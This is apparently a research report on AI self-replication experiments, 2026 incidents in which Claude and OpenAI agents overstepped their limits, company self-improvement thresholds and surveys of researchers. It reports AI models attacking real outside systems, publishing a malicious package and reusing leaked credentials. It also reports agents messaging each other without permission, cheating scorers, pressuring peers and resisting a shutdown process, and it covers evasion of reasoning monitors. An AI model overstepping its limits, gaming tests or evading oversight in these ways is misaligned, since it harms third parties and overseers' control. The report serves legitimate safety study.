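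In one run with extended reasoning, Qwen3-8B went from one copy to two, saw that the service was still overloaded, and checked whether the new copy had started working before adding more. Without extended reasoning, the same model tended to add several copies at once. It made too many copies in seven of ten runs without extended reasoning and in five of ten with it. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the excess coming from haste.

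A stronger test would give the agent someone else's program to look after under the same threat. If the agent made as many copies of that program, the copying could be explained without a wish to survive. The models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's 2026 incidents are better evidence that models overstep, because Claude attacked real systems. In each case, Claude was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag, from a fictional company's computer. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

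Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, though milder cases may exist. Most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack an outside system, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate.

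The incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. This is close to misreading an instruction. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude went ahead much less often. In the original run, though, it made almost no effort to check its assumption before attacking.

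An internal research model's task became impossible when its target machine shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model tried harder to finish. It looked for the machine, decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, and broke into systems belonging to unrelated organizations. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but in reruns from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping, and it might never stop if its decisions were closely linked.

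Anthropic also reran the exercise with an added rule that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This is strong evidence that it was overstepping to finish the task, since an agent with another use for the stolen access would have had a reason to carry on.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that examine new packages. The model used login details leaked by one of these systems to get into the security company's live database.

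Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time and out of context, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1% of the evidence. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, adding more signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%.

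Mythos 5 responded better to plain statements. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package in every rerun where a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A misread instruction therefore explains only part of its behavior, because the model could understand the limit and still exceed it a few steps later.

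In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, which relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it has studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently.

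### Agents that helped one another cheat

The OpenAI incident involved far more agents. In July 2026, the company ran tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. About 1,200 found an unauthorized way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

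OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to four patterns: agents cheated to score well, refused to give up on tasks that looked impossible, exchanged messages without permission, and took on other agents' goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI's summary does not include the total number of transcripts the company searched.

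Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) looks at the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could give several.

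| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system did the sorting, and the researchers had no time to check it in detail. Still, the reasons strongly suggest reward hacking. Agents already knew how to produce the correct flags but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

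Many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none that tried. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same study, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

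Some agents went beyond their own tasks to collect access and information that might help the wider group, and one noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Of both companies' incidents, this came closest to agents pursuing a goal nobody had set, although the goal grew out of a shared effort to pass the test.

The agents' conduct is also evidence against a strong drive to survive. Several agreed to experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help others cheat. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then went ahead after deciding that its own chance of success was already close to zero. An agent that cared most about continuing to run would have refused. But these agents had little left to gain, and they may have cared more about passing the test than about continuing to run.

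OpenAI's agents have misbehaved in other tests too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had taken over an outside wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI described this as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Without one, the number of cases a company publishes doesn't reliably show how often its models misbehave.

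### How often models overstep, and how cheating spreads

Newer Claude models overstep less often in tests. Anthropic built an exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, as in the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

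These rates don't estimate how often the models would overstep in ordinary use, where few tasks require breaking a rule. The rates are also harder to interpret if models suspect they are being tested. But even a low rate can matter for a widely used model. If 100 agents each had an independent 1% chance of overstepping, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

The software around a model also affects how it behaves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions, protections that the agents in the incident had lacked.

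Tests of single agents can miss how misconduct spreads between agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that knew the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The 700 attackers were a small fraction of all the agents launched. But among the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. This doesn't prove that the others' example changed their behavior, because many agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. A controlled test would give agents the same tasks with and without access to the messages.

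Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during the run. It also found that training had rewarded the probing. Anthropic found no single cause for its models' biased reasoning, which did not become more common during the training runs it examined. Both companies are now training models to behave better in such situations, and OpenAI rewards its models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

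### What would lead a system to copy itself?

OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters by July 19 and had stolen login details for other systems. In their accounts of the 2026 incidents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports an agent trying to copy its own weights. METR says that, outside artificial scenarios, it knows of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Unasked replication therefore seems most likely where extra copies would help an agent finish a task, as they did in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

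A system that copies itself to complete a task could still be hard to control. OpenAI's agents kept going for days after they had the correct flags, and an agent with an impossible task may never reach a stopping point. In seven of ten runs of Zhang and colleagues' second scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved its service out of reach of the process that was shrinking it. The model was following its prompt, which told it to keep the service available, but an operator who needed the service's computers back would have faced the same obstacle as if the model had been trying to survive.

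METR concluded in spring 2026 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small operation without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Acting against instructions has reached roughly the second level of the maturity scale, at which a system completes the whole sequence in an easy test. OpenAI's agents adopted a goal that nobody had set, acted on it for days and turned back to OpenAI's own network after Hugging Face locked them out. The third level requires the same conduct in everyday use, which this incident doesn't show because it happened during hacking tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19, when a security alert drew attention to them, 11 days after the agents had set up their message board.

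## Which self-improvement and replication thresholds do AI companies say they have reached?

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of capability, called thresholds. When a company decides whether a new model has reached a threshold, it gives an official estimate of how close that model is to a dangerous capability. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the lower of its two thresholds for self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and in August it said that AI had not yet sped up its research that much. Both companies have stopped treating replication as a trigger for safeguards.

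Companies follow similar procedures. Staff test a model and compare the results with the written threshold, and the company's leaders decide whether the model has reached it. If it has, the company adds safeguards before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

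### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's wording in the table comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's definitions come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its November rulings use the same two levels. Google DeepMind's thresholds come from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

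| Threshold | What the model can do or has done | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Tightens security and puts safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Does research at a superhuman level, or cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months | Applies safeguards during development too, and halts development until it has defined adequate ones |
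| Anthropic, automated research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress | Logs and analyzes all critical development work, tests models for dangerous goals, and gets an outside review of its risk report |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Protects the weights better and reviews safety before release or large-scale internal use |
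| Google DeepMind, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with still stronger protection of the weights |

A model can pass one company's threshold and be far from another's, because the thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps researchers, while Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling in how fast AI models improve. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the pace of improvement, after readers pointed out that its wording could also mean the help researchers get. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

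By the earlier formula relating research labor to overall progress, doubling the pace, as in Anthropic's threshold, takes roughly nine times the labor, and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level takes roughly 81 times. OpenAI's High level is therefore probably much easier to reach than any of the others defined by a number. The baselines also differ: OpenAI compares with 2024, and Anthropic with the fastest pace seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

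Anthropic's doubling threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the gain and that the trend seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. A company that doubled its pace just by buying more chips would not meet the threshold.

### How Anthropic's threshold moved

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was dramatically accelerating progress. On February 10, 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it adopted version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer had the entry-level threshold.

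Anthropic kept part of the safeguard attached to the old threshold, although the timing makes it look as if the company moved the threshold when its models got close. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company now covers that risk in reports it publishes every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The change removed an intermediate warning, and Anthropic accepts in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

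Anthropic also weakened the consequences of reaching a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, the industry recommendations are much stricter than Anthropic's own plans, and include security strong enough to keep well-funded attackers from stealing the weights and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass.

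Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model over the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence will be rare while Anthropic has close rivals.

### What the companies ruled in 2026

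In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI calls Astra its first "externally released" model at that level, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

The ruling gives little idea of how far Astra is from Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests for the Critical level in its sections on biology and cybersecurity. Its section on self-improvement has tests for High and some additional assessments, but no set of tests for Critical.

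OpenAI responded to the High ruling partly by monitoring Astra more closely and checking its alignment. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that the model had reached the threshold but doubts that these measures would be enough in the cases that matter most. His doubt has some support in the system card, which reports that in some tests Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good behavior in alignment tests less reassuring.

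In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" the activities involved in research, and rated the risk from automated research as very low. Either full automation or a twofold speedup would cross Anthropic's threshold, and by autumn the company was much closer to the speedup. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup in October, with a margin of error that easily includes 2.

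Whether Anthropic is judged to have crossed the threshold could therefore depend on the choice of method. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, which would leave Anthropic clearly below the threshold. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold before its benchmark scores show it. The automation condition looks easier to meet, since METR attributes most of the speedup to AI.

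Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's research thresholds. In the year since, Google DeepMind has let agents run some of the experiments for new Gemini models.

### How much depends on judgment

Deciding whether a model has reached any of these thresholds takes more than a single test score. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic has also used surveys of its own staff as evidence, including the one that METR criticized.

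Companies facing similar uncertainty can also reach opposite decisions, depending on whether they require evidence that a model has crossed a threshold or evidence that it hasn't. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its next model, and it applied its strictest security rules. In February Anthropic also found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached its entry-level research threshold, but decided that the model had not. As a precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Under OpenAI's approach, Anthropic might have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold.

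Outside organizations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but none tested its capacity for self-improvement, according to the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because companies have a commercial interest in continuing. It also objects that OpenAI has never defined what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt until those safeguards exist, so if OpenAI ruled a model Critical, it would have to stop without knowing what would allow it to restart.

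Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information. The oversight trust can request a review at other times. METR checked Anthropic more thoroughly than anyone checked OpenAI's ruling on whether GPT-5.5 had reached the self-improvement threshold, but other researchers cannot repeat METR's study without the confidential evidence.

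### How replication stopped being a trigger

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the next level of safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. In October 2024 the company made replication a "checkpoint", which called for further testing but did not require the safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds in version 3.0. None of the four thresholds in the current policy is about replication.

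Anthropic still considers the possibility of replication. Its February report lists a model stealing its own weights and operating independently as one of eight ways a model could commit sabotage. The company rated the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". It now considers a model's ability to replicate together with whether the model has dangerous goals and whether anyone would notice. The drawback is that an increase in that ability no longer has any automatic effect.

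OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved replication from its "tracked" categories to its "research" categories. The company tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that the company can measure it. Research categories are for risks that are poorly understood or lack good tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model's ability to replicate therefore no longer affects whether OpenAI can release the model.

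Palisade's experiment is partial evidence against the claim that replication is too hard to measure. Air and colleagues could compare models by how often they produced a working copy, but their test left out earning money, finding suitable machines and surviving attempts at removal. OpenAI could reasonably say that nobody has a good test of lasting replication. A company could still set a threshold for the part that researchers can measure, as companies do with other risks.

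A better argument for the change is that other thresholds cover many of the same risks. To escape, a closed model would have to get past the company's defenses and steal its own weights, which is a cybersecurity problem. OpenAI now rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, so a separate replication threshold might add little to the security around them.

However, Palisade's results show a gap in this argument. Claude's success rate rose steeply between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 because the newer model was better at installing a copy, not at breaking in. A threshold based on hacking would have missed most of that improvement. Anthropic dropped replication as a threshold in February 2026, the same month Opus 4.6 came out.

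The models that can most easily copy themselves today are open-weight models such as Qwen and GLM, which anyone can run without OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. Restoring the trigger at those two companies would not cover these models.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, but neither gave a self-improvement or replication threshold as the reason. OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18. Smaller training runs and work on customer products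 continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

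A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to make the safety decision earlier than under the existing framework. That framework applies High safeguards before release, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing.

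On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

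Amodei also announced an experiment that bears more directly on self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research, which delays the model's help in building its successor. How much this slows research depends on how often new models arrive. If one arrived every three months, Anthropic's researchers would be working with the previous model about 15% of the time. The wait gives staff time to find problems in a model before it influences the next one, but two weeks may be too short to find problems that appear only in long projects.

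Both companies say competition limits how much they can slow down alone. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not said exactly where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass it.

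## Which technical steps do researchers say are still missing?

When a company concludes that a model is below a threshold, outsiders learn little about what the model still can't do. Researchers who have discussed the missing steps mostly agree that AI systems can take over the engineering side of AI research. They disagree about whether AI can choose worthwhile ideas and judge results, and about whether larger versions of today's models will learn to do so without a new discovery. Much of the evidence comes from small interview studies, from which we can learn why researchers disagree but not how common each view is.

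### What 25 researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers how AI might automate AI research, and 17 described roughly the same three stages. First, AI tools speed up the work of people who still check everything. Next, they become collaborators that handle parts of a project while people choose the direction. Finally, AI systems run complete research cycles on their own. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, adds that in this last stage, results improve when people stop overseeing the work. Anthropic's 2026 supervision project fits the second stage, because agents designed every experiment but people chose the problem.

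Computing power came up most often as an obstacle, in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Field and colleagues also report that 15 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two participants thought the real difficulty was validation, since AI can easily produce many ideas but must also reject the bad ones. A doctoral student said this is hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but a model tends to learn what is typical of its training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the exceptional ideas in advance.

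Field reports that 12 of the 21 participants who took a clear position expected continued scaling to produce systems that match human AI researchers. Some of the others thought AI needed a breakthrough in memory, creativity or taste, or in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Field says the participants disagreed about whether a paradigm-shifting idea differs in degree or in kind from what models already produce.

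The same doctoral student thought the language models of the time could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to do pretraining within a year or two.

### Who took part, and who sorted the answers

Only 14% of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through related workshops, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The researchers deliberately included critics, but the sample probably still leans toward people who take the subject seriously. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, while one participant doubted that most AI researchers think about it.

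Field alone sorted the participants' reasons into themes, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have counted them the same way. Claude sorted participants into broader categories, such as those who saw a clear path and those who saw major obstacles, and had to support each choice with quotations, which makes errors easier to catch. But the team told participants it would delete the anonymized transcripts when the research was complete, so outsiders will not be able to repeat the sorting. The paper also reports in one place that all but one participant accepted that autonomous improvement was possible, and in another that two clearly dismissed it.

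The counts also depend on what participants happened to mention. Someone who never brought up data may still consider it a serious constraint. Even if the 21 people with a clear position had been a random sample, the 12 who expected scaling to be enough could represent anywhere from about 37% to 76% of researchers.

Most participants at leading companies saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics were more divided and several saw fundamental obstacles. To explain the split, participants said that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. They also said that academics have seen decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

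Those explanations concern incentives and culture, but company researchers may also have better evidence. They work with new models before the public does and have seen earlier objections proved wrong. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic supports their view of the pace of progress, since it found a larger speedup than many outsiders had expected, but it doesn't show whether AI needs a breakthrough to produce the rarest kind of idea. Not all academics are doubtful, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

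### Obstacles named in 2024

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They said AI had to improve in reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. All eight expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years, but they disagreed about how soon it would happen. Two thought that within those five years agents would be able to program and run experiments from a plain-language description, while another called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound.

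Owen showed participants sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a language model, retraining the model and measuring the effect. Six of the eight thought an AI system that could do such tasks would automate a significant part of AI research, and six doubted this would happen soon. Two years later, agents routinely do similar work. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median researcher reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Even if output only doubled, that 100% gain would be well above the pessimist's upper bound.

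Test scores have risen quickly too. *AI R&D Automation* reports results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper by installing its software, running it and analyzing the results. GPT-4o scored 21.5% in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% at the test's launch to 64.4% in February 2026.

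Reliability has improved less completely. One of Owen's participants said it matters in research because, when an agent tries a new model design and reports failure, the researcher has to know whether the design was bad or the agent made a mistake. Otherwise, the researcher learns very little from a failed experiment. As an example of novelty, another participant described finding training methods that work on very large models even though they have never worked on small ones.

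For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), Jared Leibowich and colleagues asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every worker, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much labor, but computing power would keep growing at its usual rate. Most of the five said the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on progress.

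The researchers estimated that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. One thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three. By the earlier formula relating labor to overall progress, 900 times the labor would make progress 15.5 times as fast, near the top of their range. The researchers disagreed most about how much more could be done with limited computing power through better planning. One estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, while another estimated it would make that work ten times as fast.

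This constraint has not clearly shrunk, unlike the engineering obstacles in Owen's study. It also came up most often in Field's interviews, 17 months later. Forethought recruited its five participants through existing contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. Their agreement that experiments would hold AI back is therefore more notable than it would be from sceptics.

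### What larger surveys asked

Larger surveys rarely ask directly which steps are missing. Owen cites one by the research group AI Impacts that asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do their job. The answers ranged from years to centuries away, but they don't show which obstacles the researchers had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts predict what share of the panel's experts would, by the end of 2030, consider each of seven weaknesses a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems.

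| Weakness | Median forecast of the share of experts who will call it serious in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Knowing what it does not know, and continuing to learn | 55% |
| Coping with unfamiliar kinds of problems | 50% |
| Working in the physical world | 50% |
| Stating false information | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

These figures are predictions of what the panel will think, so 55% does not mean a 55% chance that AI will still have the weakness. Many panelists also don't build AI systems, including 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy organizations. The order of the figures is still informative. Many panelists expected engineers to solve the memory problem with better ways to store and retrieve information, but saw no clear way to make a model identify gaps in its knowledge and teach itself a missing skill.

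LEAP's panelists disagreed strongly about whether scaling and better post-training would be enough to overcome these weaknesses. More optimistic panelists tended to think that more computing power, larger models and more data would improve reasoning and memory. More doubtful panelists often argued that the weaknesses are linked and that overcoming them would require entirely new kinds of AI systems.

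In its later survey, on AI research, the panel underestimated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment below the article that this score came from solving five of 15 problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. Most of the other questions were on subjects such as hiring and data centers, and they reveal little about which research skills AI lacks.

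METR (2025) worked with the institute on a small pilot survey about what evidence would change forecasters' minds. The survey asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. Progress was measured by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better methods. To meet the threshold, effective compute had to grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown ninefold a year over those six years, it would have to grow 729-fold a year for two years.

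The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the figures would be 20.5% and 18%, removing most of the disagreement. Better results on tasks lasting a day would make little difference, partly because many participants already expected them. The experts' estimate barely moved in either case, so they may have already expected AI to succeed at month-long projects too, or had other doubts, such as the supply of computing power. These medians are fragile because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

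### The missing steps compared

AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) draws on expert interviews, a workshop and earlier research. Most of the interviewees think scaling may be enough, but most still considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. Toner, Beers and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). They expect high levels of automation to require progress on long tasks, on "messy" tasks with unclear goals, and on learning new facts and skills while working.

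Kwa (2026), however, argues in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that such forecasts don't depend on AI having superhuman research taste or automating all programming. AI might still need human-level research taste.

| Missing step | Who names it | Who doubts that it is a barrier | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Many of the 15 participants who separated ideas from execution (Field and colleagues); most experts in AISI's interviews, as original insight | Kwa, if it means superhuman taste; Anthropic, which credits most progress to trying things and fixing what breaks | Claude became better at suggesting next steps, but rarely beat researchers who had chosen well |
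| Reliability over long projects | Owen's participants; AISI; Toner and colleagues | Researchers who expect the growth in time horizons to continue | Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but at 50% reliability |
| Learning on the job | Toner and colleagues; some experts in AISI's interviews; many LEAP panelists | Panelists who expect better memory systems to be enough | Notes from earlier attempts raised a small model's success at installing models from 45% to as much as 84%, without changing its weights |
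| Computing power for experiments | 11 of 25 participants (Field and colleagues); most of the five in Forethought's interviews | Eth and Davidson, who think AI researchers could work around much of the limit | No company has tested AI research on fixed hardware |
| Trustworthy measures of success | Two of 25 participants, as validation (Field and colleagues); AISI, as tasks that are hard to check | Field, in part: computers can check code automatically, which should help AI research advance faster than other fields | Agents cheated on PostTrainBench and in OpenAI's hacking tests |

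Evidence of progress is strongest for long tasks. One of Field's participants, at a leading AI company, planned around a time horizon of 40 hours, which seemed about five doublings away in 2025. Getting there from 16 hours takes 1.3 more doublings, or a little over five months at the recent pace. But a 40-hour project with a checkable answer is easier than most 40-hour research projects, whose goals may change as results come in.

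Learning on the job is harder to assess because a system can do it either by saving notes to read later or by using a model that keeps improving from experience. Saving notes already works, as the installation test shows, but the agent has to find the right note and fit it into the text it can process at once. A person who learns a skill doesn't have to look it up each time, and some of AISI's experts thought that general human-level AI would need models that similarly keep learning after release. Others may be right that good notes are enough for AI research, where much of what a newcomer needs is already in code and experiment logs.

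If researchers could score ideas as reliably as they score code, they could train models to have better research taste. Trial and error can replace some taste, but only if experiments take little computing power and the agent reports their results correctly. The shortage of computing power makes taste more important, because a researcher who can run only ten experiments needs better judgment than one who can run a thousand.

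### One step left or several breakthroughs?

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. They describe four:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, and faster progress removes each remaining obstacle.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the work, but its research yields too little to keep progress accelerating.
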